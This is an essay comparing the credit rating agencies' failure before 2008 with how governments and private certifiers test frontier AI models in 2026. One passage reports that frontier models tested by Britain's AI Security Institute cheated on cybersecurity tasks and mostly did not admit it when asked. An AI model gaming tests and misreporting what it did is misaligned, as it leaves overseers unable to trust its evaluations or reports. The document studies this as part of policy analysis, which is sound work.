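# Credit rating agencies before 2008 as a warning against a single common assessor of AI risk

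## How credit ratings worked and what happened to them in 2007 and 2008

Credit rating agencies are companies that grade debts by how likely the borrower is to repay. Three of them, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. In the years before 2008, investors, banks and regulators relied on their grades to judge bonds backed by American home loans, and the agencies gave most of those bonds, by value, their highest grade. The agencies turned out to be wrong about the same bonds at the same time. When they began lowering the grades in July 2007, the market for the bonds froze, and the financial crisis followed.

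Governments have begun to set up public bodies that test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, for dangerous capabilities or behavior, usually before release. If developers, customers and legislators all come to rely on one such body, they will all share its mistakes. What we can learn from the rating agencies about relying on one assessor of AI risk depends on why the agencies failed. People still dispute this, and the dispute is hard to follow without some knowledge of finance.

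### What a rating claims

S&P and Fitch write their ratings as AAA, AA, A, BBB and so on downwards, and Moody's writes Aaa, Aa, A, Baa. Everything from the top down to BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) counts as investment grade, and anything lower is called junk. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains that some ratings are based on the likelihood of a default and others on the expected loss, which is that likelihood multiplied by the share of the money the holder would lose in a default. Moody's uses expected loss, and its benchmark for Aaa was an expected loss of less than 0.0016% over five years, or $16 on a holding of $1 million.

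This is a very strong claim about a debt. If a bond has a one in 10,000 chance of defaulting within five years, and a default would cost the holder a fifth of the money, the expected loss on $1 million is $20, which is too high to meet the benchmark.

Nobody can check such a precise claim against a single bond. The only test is the record of many bonds over a long time, and for mortgage bonds that record looked superb. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2011) cites S&P's own finding that only 0.04% of mortgage securities originally rated AAA had defaulted by September 15, 2007. The mass downgrades had begun two months earlier. Losses take a long time to reach the safest bonds in a deal, so a nearly perfect record did not rule out the losses to come.

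### How risky loans became top-rated bonds

To make a mortgage security, an issuer (usually an investment bank) pools a large number of home loans and sells bonds that are paid from the borrowers' monthly payments. The bonds are divided into layers, or tranches, which draw on the same pool and differ only in the order in which they are paid. Payments go to the senior tranche first and the junior tranche last, so the junior tranche takes the first losses when borrowers stop paying.

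Coval and colleagues show the effect of the layering with a simple example. Two bonds each pay $1 or nothing, and each has a 10% chance of paying nothing. An issuer pools them and sells two new claims on the pool, each of which also pays $1 or nothing. The junior claim pays only if both bonds pay, while the senior claim pays if at least one does.

If the two failures are independent, the senior claim defaults only 1% of the time (10% of 10%), because both bonds have to fail, while the junior claim defaults 19% of the time. Two mediocre bonds have become one fairly safe claim and one bad one. But if the bonds always fail together, the senior claim defaults 10% of the time, just like the original bonds. The pool's expected loss is 20 cents on $2 in both cases. Tranching only determines who bears that loss, and how well it protects the senior holder depends on whether the bonds fail together.

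The default correlation measures the bonds' tendency to default together, and in this example it runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). Under Coval and colleagues' definition, the senior claim's chance of default works out to 1% plus 9% times the correlation. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles that chance, from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. An analyst can therefore be exactly right about each bond and still be badly wrong about the senior claim by misjudging the correlation, which no one can observe directly and which past data may hardly reveal.

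Bigger pools make the effect stronger. With three independent bonds and three claims, the most senior claim defaults 0.1% of the time and the middle one 2.8%, so two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than the original bonds. Real pools were far larger, and *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that issuers typically structured 70% to 85% of a deal as AAA tranches.

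The tranches below AAA were harder to sell. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO) transformed the mortgage market by creating a new source of demand for these weaker tranches. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) describes a CDO that might hold BBB tranches from 100 mortgage pools. The issuer pools those tranches, divides the new pool into tranches, and takes the new tranches to the rating agencies, which rate many of them AAA.

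The small example can be extended to this second round by pairing the junior claim, which has a 19% chance of default, with an identical junior claim on two other bonds. A senior claim on the pair fails only if both junior claims fail, which happens 3.6% of the time if all the bonds default independently. Two claims that were each riskier than the original bonds have produced one that is much safer than those bonds. But if the second junior claim always fails when the first does, the new senior claim fails 19% of the time, nearly twice as often as the original bonds. In percentage points, the second round appears to reduce risk by more than the first, and the risk can also rise by more if the pools are less independent than they look.

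The assets in these CDOs were not very separate, so an investor with a share in a hundred of them held something close to a single bet on American house prices. Benmelech and Dlugosz had data on the contents of 534 CDOs that were issued from 2005 to 2007 and covered by two large bond insurers. On average, 70% of the underlying securities were mortgage or home equity securities, and another 19% were pieces of other CDOs that also depended on housing. About three-quarters of the CDOs' contents traced back to mortgages made in 2005 and 2006.

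### How far the top grade spread

The commission took Moody's as its case study. In a 2010 report on the agencies, the commission's staff found that Moody's had rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007. By value, 90% of the mortgage securities and 84% of the CDOs got Aaa. In *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides*, Angelides (2010), the commission's chairman, said that Moody's gave Aaa to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, more than 30 every working day, and that four American corporations held the same grade at the time he spoke.

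Coval and colleagues cite a Fitch figure that roughly 60% of structured products worldwide, which include mortgage securities and CDOs, were rated AAA, against less than 1% of corporate issues. The comparison is a little unfair, because the people who built mortgage securities designed them to reach a particular grade, and a company does not design itself that way. But buyers saw the same AAA rating on both, and Coval and colleagues argue that the common scale gave investors an illusion of comparability.

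By the end of the boom, Moody's and S&P were each rating more than 90% of new mortgage securities, so at least four in five had ratings from both. The market therefore did not strictly depend on a single assessor, but the two agencies' ratings nearly always agreed.

### From the first warnings to the mass downgrades

American house prices peaked in 2006, after rising 89% since 2000 by the figure Angelides used. Much of the lending behind the rise made sense only if prices kept going up. Borrowers who could not manage the payments could refinance against the higher value of their houses, but only while prices were rising. By 2006, according to the Senate subcommittee, nearly half of new mortgages were subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit), loans with little or no documentation of income, or home equity loans.

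In October 2006 Moody's Economy.com, the economics subsidiary of the Moody's group, published a report warning of the dangers of an overheated housing market. Moody's rating business carried on much as before. Weill (2010), who ran the team that monitored Moody's ratings of mortgage securities, says in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* that in early 2007 Moody's believed the securities it had rated had sufficient credit protection.

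By early 2007, subprime loans were visibly going bad. Two sizeable subprime lenders failed in December 2006, and 22 had closed by late February. In January nearly 10% of subprime loans were delinquent, 68% more than a year before. In February the ABX, a traded index of contracts that insure subprime mortgage securities against default, fell sharply, meaning that sellers were charging much more for this insurance. Anyone watching the index could see the market's growing doubts about these bonds five months before the agencies downgraded them in large numbers.

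The Senate subcommittee found that S&P downgraded 739 mortgage securities and 25 CDO securities in the first half of 2007, and that Moody's downgraded about 480 mortgage securities. These downgrades came gradually, and the agencies kept issuing new AAA ratings alongside them. In the first week of July, S&P issued more than 1,500 new ratings of mortgage securities, almost as many as in an average month that spring. Moody's issued about 675 between July 5 and July 11, nearly double its usual weekly number. The subcommittee suspected that the agencies were rushing deals through to collect fees before the mass downgrades. The timing looks bad, but the subcommittee raised this as a question and did not prove it.

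On July 10, 2007, S&P announced that it was considering downgrading 612 subprime mortgage securities with an original value of $7.35 billion. The same day, Moody's downgraded 399 and put another 32 on review, $5.2 billion in all. On July 12, S&P downgraded 498 of its 612. The following week Inman (2007), a property news service, reported that Fitch was considering downgrading 170 subprime securities worth $7.1 billion. The subcommittee asked S&P and Moody's how they came to act within two days of each other, and neither could produce any meaningful record of its reasons from the time.

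Markets fell at once. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the Dow Jones index dropped 148 points and the dollar hit a new low against the euro. Yet according to the Moody's announcement, which the finance blog CalculatedRisk reprinted in *More Ratings News* (2007), the cuts affected only 6.8% by number, and 1.2% by value, of the subprime first-mortgage securities that Moody's had rated in 2006. The gap between the two percentages suggests that the cuts fell mostly on small tranches that were among the last in line for repayment. Investors were presumably frightened by what the cuts implied about the more senior tranches. Angelides pointed out that house prices had by then fallen only about 4% from their peak.

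The agencies kept giving top ratings even after this. Angelides compared Moody's to a laboratory that tests toasters for safety and, when the toasters start catching fire, speeds up the assembly line. In July and August 2007, Moody's gave its highest rating to seven tranches of Delphinus CDO 2007-1, a $1.6 billion CDO, and S&P then gave its highest rating to six. Downgrades began that year, and by the end of 2008 all of these tranches were rated junk. In late August 2007, Eric Kolchinsky, a managing director in the Moody's CDO group, warned superiors that the agency was already preparing to downgrade deals it had rated that spring and could not go on rating new ones in the same way.

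The CDO downgrades came next. In October 2007 Moody's downgraded more than 270 CDO securities with an original value of $10 billion. In December it downgraded another $14 billion and had a further $105 billion under review. On January 30, 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch over 6,300 subprime mortgage securities and over 1,900 CDO securities, with a combined original value of $534 billion. Benmelech and Dlugosz count 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded over 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated Aaa. The average downgrade of a structured security also grew, from two and a half steps on the rating scale in 2006 to nearly five in 2007 and between five and six in the first nine months of 2008.

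People disagree about how much harm the downgrades themselves did. The Senate subcommittee called them the immediate trigger of the crisis, "perhaps more than any other single event". Some investors had to sell bonds that lost investment grade, and issuers could not find buyers for new deals. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the agencies' failures were "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". In a statement quoted in HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*, S&P replied that its downgrades reflected a collapse in credit quality and did not cause it. S&P has a point about the order of events, since the loans were failing and the ABX had fallen well before July. But a late, sudden correction can do damage that an early, gradual one would not, and S&P's reply does not rebut that part of the criticism.

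### Downgrades and losses

A downgrade lowers a security's rating but doesn't necessarily mean that investors have lost money, and downgrades and losses differed more in this crisis than most accounts suggest. For securities issued in 2006, the commission's staff found that Moody's had downgraded about 80% of its Aaa mortgage tranches, while just under 10% were "materially impaired", Moody's term for securities that had suffered losses or were about to. Among Aaa tranches of CDOs, over 90% had been downgraded and over 80% were materially impaired.

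So the two products failed differently. At that stage, most top-rated mortgage tranches from 2006 had fallen in price and been downgraded, but their holders had not lost principal. Most top-rated CDO tranches had already lost money or were about to. This is what we would expect from the small example when failures coincide, because the CDOs consisted largely of the mortgage tranches that took losses first, and those failed together.

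Write-downs at banks and insurers show the same split. Benmelech and Dlugosz count $520 billion in write-downs at large institutions worldwide, of which $218 billion came from CDOs of this kind and $85 billion from residential mortgage securities held directly. Yet the CDOs rated by Moody's had been worth less than a sixth as much as the mortgage securities it rated. Citigroup wrote down $34 billion on the CDOs, the insurer AIG $33 billion and Merrill Lynch $26 billion.

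The mortgage ratings were not close to right, even if losses on the impaired tranches were small. If the 2006 Aaa tranches were of equal size, and each of the roughly 10% that were impaired lost only 1% of its principal, the average loss across all of them would be about 0.1%, some sixty times Moody's benchmark. That benchmark averages over good years and bad, so one bad year's bonds can't show by themselves that it was wrong, but bad luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

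Other published figures are higher, mostly because they cover a narrower set of securities. The most common one is that more than 90% of AAA subprime securities from 2006 and 2007 fell to junk. It comes from data that the Senate subcommittee took from BlackRock, an asset manager, and it leaves out loans to stronger borrowers. The full data give the share of securities originally rated AAA that had fallen to junk by February 2010, by year of issue and kind of loan. The last column covers option ARMs, which are adjustable-rate loans whose borrowers may choose to pay so little each month that the debt grows.

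| Year of issue | Prime, fixed rate | Subprime | Option ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3% | 11% | 50% |
| 2005 | 39% | 53% | 76% |
| 2006 | 81% | 93% | 97% |
| 2007 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

The bottom rows of the table show little difference by borrower quality. AAA securities from 2007 backed by ordinary fixed-rate loans to good borrowers fell to junk about as often as the subprime ones. Down each column, however, the results differ greatly by date. If the agencies had only misjudged subprime borrowers, the prime securities should have done much better than they did. The pattern fits a mistake about something that all the loans of those two years had in common, and the obvious candidate is that they were made against house prices at or near the peak.

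Writers disagree about why the agencies made this mistake, and why they made it together. In the fall of 2007, after a company meeting about the downgrades, a Moody's managing director wrote that the errors made the firm look "either incompetent at credit analysis, or like we sold our soul to the devil", and allowed that it might be a bit of both. Some later writers argue that payment corrupted the ratings, because the sellers of securities, who had long since replaced investors as the agencies' paying customers, also chose which agency would rate each security. Others blame the rating models, which relied on similar assumptions and thin data, so that an error about house prices affected thousands of ratings at once. A third group points to the law, since financial rules had made ratings compulsory for many investors, who had to act on them whether or not they believed them. Dissenters argue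 that ratings mattered less than these explanations assume, partly because top-rated mortgage tranches lost far less money in the long run than the downgrades implied.

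## Who tests frontier AI models for governments at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, no assessor of AI holds the position that the three rating agencies held in 2006. The United States, Britain and the European Union each have public bodies that test frontier models or have the power to, and American legislators are considering several schemes for private assessors. Outside the EU, a public body can usually test a model only if its developer agrees. The terms of testing matter because each explanation of the rating agencies' failure depends on some feature of their arrangement, such as who hired them or what legal effect their ratings had.

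### The American test for hacking ability

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It provides for testing AI models for a single danger, their use in attacking computer systems. Several departments must develop a classified benchmark and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other security and science officials.

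Developers take part voluntarily. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses. The order provides for no further test before general release.

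Unlike an AAA rating, which was a claim that a bond was safe, the NSA director's designation is a claim that a model is good at hacking. It doesn't cover how well the developer has guarded the model against misuse. Investors all over the world could see credit ratings, but the government shares its cyber assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A company that buys access to a model can't rely on a result it never sees, although it may take the model's release as a sign that the government found nothing alarming.

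Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in its testing provisions authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but the clause does not ban either one. Congress could still create a licensing scheme, and the government keeps whatever other powers it had. The government has already acted outside the voluntary process by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

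The order gave the departments 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official said they met the deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). But Wang reported on August 4 that the White House had not released the document, the metrics or a starting date (*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner still could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

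Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly says that a bill to require approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The public evidence only partly supports this view. The Anthropic suspension shows that the government can force a developer to withdraw a model, but not what would happen to a developer that declined the tests. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders have little evidence on that question.

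If participation really is voluntary, the process has gaps. The Congressional Research Service points out that major developers could decline, that the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, and that the review could be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear which organizations will do the technical work.

### The Commerce Department's center

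The United States also has a civilian tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has become weaker over the same months. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive major new models before and after their public release. The agreements did not provide for publishing the results or include every frontier developer. Order 14409 gives NIST a consulting role and doesn't mention CAISI.

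ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8, describes a small office in some disorder. In April the government hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the president's preferred term for AI. It has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

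Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this account. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the center influence and money.

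The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the center was set up to test, has asked policymakers to increase its funding. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The current administration has changed the center's name, leadership and reporting lines, and without such a law any administration can do so largely as it likes.

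### Britain

The British government set up its AI Security Institute after the first international AI safety summit in 2023. The institute tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and risk of misuse. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, according to an Associated Press comparison. It has no statutory power to demand access to a model, so before release it can test only the models that developers agree to share.

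Unlike the American center at present, the institute publishes its findings, including unflattering ones. In July it reported that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most did not acknowledge it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Such results also affect how far test scores can be trusted.

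The institute's dependence on consent became clear in September. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It said it wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partner countries. By October 11 the administration had reversed itself, and developers could again give Britain early access, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

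Although the episode was short, it matters because British tests provide a second opinion, from a body with its own staff and methods, on models that American agencies may also have examined. If Washington can interrupt that testing with a request to two companies, the world could come to rely on one assessor without anyone having decided that it should.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model do harmful things), and to assess and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

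The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. Article 92 of the Act allows it to evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough or to investigate a Europe-wide risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

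However, the Act lets developers release a model without waiting for a verdict, and they do the routine testing themselves. The code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 to help them comply also calls for outside evaluators in many cases, but the developer picks them. So the public body with the strongest legal powers mostly oversees tests that others carry out.

### Auditors and private certifiers

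American policy is meanwhile moving toward assessors that developers hire. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company promised to set up internal controls and to work with an "independent external auditor" who would check whether the controls were effective. The auditor would report to a committee of the company's own board.

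Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4 that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force Trump created after the accord, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire their auditors. The text of the accord also allows that its steps might later become law. These auditors examine how a company manages its models, which is different from testing what a model can do.

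Other proposals would give private assessors official status. Usually, the government would set safety outcomes and license private certifiers, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would compete to certify developers against those outcomes. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to Dean Ball, whose version the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that fixed rules would soon be outdated. They say private certifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would give them a reason to keep their standards current.

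The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed certifiers, who would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would instead have given developers protection from tort liability (lawsuits for harm) if they met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state's attorney general. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five certifiers. Their certificates would help a developer in court but not shield it completely.

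Proposals in Congress have recently become stricter. They now include a revised FRONTIER Act and two newer texts, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model is released. None would override stronger state laws.

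Some state laws rely more on disclosure than on certificates. California's SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, and it empowers public bodies to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The table sets out the main arrangements and proposals. The FRONTIER Act appears in its July form.

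| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who sees the result | What follows in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber tests (Order 14409) | The president, by naming the NSA director | Government | Federal agencies, and developers "as appropriate" | Nothing automatic |
| US Commerce Department center | Government, with the developer's consent | Government | Government and developer; the center has stopped publishing | Nothing automatic |
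| Auditors under the Joint Commitment | Developer | Developer | A committee of the developer's board | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government, with the developer's consent | Government | Government and developer; the public sees what the institute publishes | Nothing automatic |
| EU AI Office | The Commission for its own evaluations, the developer for routine ones | Whoever commissions the evaluation | The Commission | Possible restriction or recall of the model, and fines |
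| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developer, from licensed certifiers | Developer | Federal overseers | The largest developers must undergo the audit |
| California SB 813 (failed) | Developer, from accredited organizations | Developer | Developer, for use in court | Protection from tort liability |
| Connecticut pilot (enacted) | Developer, from up to five approved certifiers | Developer | Developer, for use in court | Some help in court, but no full shield |

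### Which AI assessors resemble the rating agencies

Private certifiers are the most like the rating agencies of all these assessors. AI Frontiers objects to the certifier schemes because developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them, which gives a certifier a financial reason to be lenient. This is also the usual complaint about the rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose securities they rated. The competition between certifiers that supporters count on could then reduce safety, if developers choose the most lenient one.

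The essay's remedy is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money, so it would have reason to assess the risk carefully. But in the mortgage crisis, the insurer AIG had a great deal of its own money at stake in CDOs and still misjudged them. Having capital at risk may make an assessor less lenient, but it won't correct mistakes the assessor is unaware of.

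The objection about fees is much weaker for a government tester, since taxpayers fund it and the developer can't take its fees elsewhere. Mingyan Liu raises a different objection to the American cyber tests in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no qualified outsider can catch errors. This is closer to the explanation that blames the credit rating agencies' models, according to which one unexamined error spread through thousands of ratings. Secrecy adds to the problem, because independent researchers can't look for flaws in a classified benchmark.

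Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money, and they already have the secure facilities that classified testing needs. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centers would be less independent of the government than of developers, since several already work for the agencies whose benchmark they would be checking.

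## The view that payment by issuers corrupted the ratings

The most familiar explanation of the agencies' failure starts with their fees. The bank selling a mortgage security chose and paid the agencies that rated it, so if it disliked the result it could take its next deal to a competitor. In *Ratings Reform*, Coffee (2011), a Columbia law professor, doubts that any serious reform is possible unless it reduces this conflict of interest. Unlike Coffee, some who think the fees did harm do not rank them first. The Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, lists the drive for market share and pressure from banks among the causes of the inaccurate ratings, together with poor models, thin resources and rules that favored investment-grade bonds. In *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, Raiter (2010), who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, begins a list of causes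 with weak government oversight.

### How issuers came to pay

Until around 1970 the agencies sold their ratings to investors by subscription. Ratings are hard to sell this way because they are only a few letters long and subscribers can pass them on to people who haven't paid. The economist Lawrence White, whom Coffee cites, thinks photocopiers and fax machines finally made this sharing unmanageable. Coffee adds that the agencies were barely profitable on subscriptions. Charging issuers solved the problem, since an agency that already had its fee could publish the rating to everyone.

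Moody's began charging companies for bond ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. For the four years in between, Moody's was paid by issuers and S&P by investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap as a natural experiment in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* While S&P charged investors, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came in bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where an agency would gain most from rating generously.

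This is about as close to a controlled test as the subject offers. It shows that issuer payment raised ratings, but not that it made them less accurate, since S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh. It also doesn't explain why issuers paid for ratings for some thirty years without anything like the disaster of 2007.

Coffee explains the puzzle by a change in the agencies' customers. When the agencies mostly rated corporate bonds, no client accounted for more than 1% of their business, because even a large company borrows in the bond market only occasionally. A company that disliked its rating therefore had little leverage over the agency. By about 2002, new structured securities had overtaken new corporate bonds, and the agencies' best customers were a few investment banks that brought them deals all year round. In 2007 Lehman Brothers alone handled 120 offerings of mortgage-backed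 securities, worth $100 billion. Six banks had just over half the market, and twelve had more than 80%.

Eric Kolchinsky, the Moody's manager who warned superiors in August 2007, told the Senate subcommittee that people at Moody's understood that a manager could lose their job over even a small drop in market share. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) quotes other testimony in which he recalled being able to refuse just one particularly questionable CDO. The banker went to another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

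Coffee also points to the growth of Fitch, whose new owner bought several smaller agencies in 2000. Banks had previously needed both Moody's and S&P for most purposes, and a third credible agency made it easier for them to threaten to drop one of the two.

Meanwhile the banks were checking fewer loans. The agencies never verified loan data themselves, but banks hired outside firms to examine a sample of the loans in each pool. The head of Clayton Holdings, one of these firms, said that early in the decade a bank might have asked it to review 25% to 40% of the subprime loans in a pool, but that by 2006 the typical share was 10%. The president of a competing firm said that buyers who meant to keep the loans had half or all of them examined. The agencies could have refused to rate pools that nobody had checked properly, but that would have meant turning away business.

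### Shopping and catering

Issuer payment can inflate ratings in two ways, and only one of them requires the agency to do anything wrong.

Suppose that a pool of loans can safely support an AAA tranche worth 75% of the deal. The pool is hard to judge, so two honest agencies each independently estimate either 70% or 80%, with equal probability. Each agency is right on average. But the bank sees both estimates before it decides which agency to hire, and it uses the higher one. It gets 80% unless both agencies say 70%, which happens a quarter of the time, so the AAA tranche averages 77.5%. The bank's choice adds 2.5 percentage points even though neither agency inflated its estimate.

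Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modeled this practice, called rating shopping, in a 2009 paper and summarized it for CEPR, a network of economists. They think it can explain why the trouble came so late. If the two agencies' answers had been 74% or 76%, shopping would have added only half a point, and the bank would have done better to publish both ratings, because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. If the answers had been 65% or 85%, shopping would have added five points. The reward for shopping therefore grows with the disagreement between agencies, and agencies disagree more about complicated securities. On this account, issuers had little reason to shop while agencies rated simple bonds, but a stronger one once mortgage securities and CDOs became complicated enough. An issuer might also make a security more complicated to get a wider choice of ratings.

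Ratings shopping misleads only investors who don't allow for it, because a buyer who knows that the bank picked the higher of two ratings can subtract 2.5 points.

In rating catering, an agency loosens its own assessment to match a more generous competitor's. Suppose one agency would allow 80% of a deal to be rated AAA and the other 70%. The stricter agency learns from the bank that its competitor is more generous, and it will lose the fee unless it finds a reason to allow 80%. The AAA tranche is no larger than it would have been under shopping, since the bank uses the higher figure either way. But the security now carries two AAA ratings, and investors take the second as independent confirmation of the first.

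In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model an agency that can gain business by understating risk, in a market where issuers buy only the most favorable ratings and some investors take ratings at face value. The value of its reputation restrains the agency. Suppose the fee is $500,000, which was apparently typical for a large CDO, and that exposure would cost the agency $5 million in later business. Inflating the rating is profitable if the chance of exposure is 5%, which makes the expected cost $250,000, but not if the chance is 20%, which makes it $1 million. Few loans default in a boom, so an inflated rating is less likely to be exposed, and the model therefore predicts more rating inflation in booms than in recessions.

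Bolton and colleagues also find that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a single one, because an issuer can shop between two agencies for the more favorable rating. This is relevant to the proposals for competing private certifiers of AI developers, since a developer could respond to an unfavorable verdict by hiring another certifier. A sole assessor would prevent this, though its verdict may be wrong.

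### Evidence from the deals

S&P used a computer model to calculate how much of a CDO could be rated AAA. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the model's results with the AAA tranches S&P actually approved for 916 CDOs. They found that S&P frequently made adjustments beyond its main model, and that these adjustments produced larger and larger AAA tranches. The CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest adjustments, which helps explain how very different pools ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

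Analysts can have good reasons to depart from a model, such as a CDO's unusually experienced manager or insurance that the model leaves out. But Griffin and Tang found that such factors did little to explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also later suffered more severe downgrades, which we would not expect if the analysts had been adding sound information.

S&P also applied its own default standards leniently. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs in the sample met only its standard for AA. Taking both departures together, Griffin and Tang conclude that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

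This is strong evidence that S&P relaxed its standards, but the relaxation can explain only part of the collapse. BBB is investment grade, and an agency that gives it expects most such securities to repay. Yet by the commission staff's count, more than 80% of the 2006 CDO tranches that Moody's had rated Aaa had suffered losses or were about to. The two figures cover different agencies and different sets of deals, so the comparison is rough. Even so, if the agencies had followed their models and rated these tranches BBB, the ratings would still have been badly wrong.

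The adjustments alone don't prove that money was the motive, and a better test is to compare people at one agency who have different incentives. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the assumptions of an agency's ratings division, which rated new deals, with those of its surveillance department, which monitored them afterwards. The ratings division made the more favorable assumptions. Neither changes in the pools, nor the time between the two reports, nor the market's collapse in 2007 accounted for the difference. The CDOs on which the ratings division had been more generous were also more likely to be downgraded later. Poor data or ignorance about housing would have affected both departments, so the difference is hard to explain unless the pursuit of new business played some role.

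Griffin, Nickerson and Tang then collected the inputs that S&P and Moody's had each used for the same 716 CDOs. The two agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of default correlation differed by 57.2%. When the researchers ran both sets of assumptions through a copy of S&P's model, the resulting AAA tranches differed in size by an average of six percentage points of the deal. Moody's assumptions were more lenient in 63% of cases.

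The published ratings showed almost none of this disagreement. In a wider sample of 2,790 CDOs, Griffin and colleagues looked at tranches that both agencies had rated and at least one had rated AAA. Both agencies had given AAA to 96.3% of these tranches by value.

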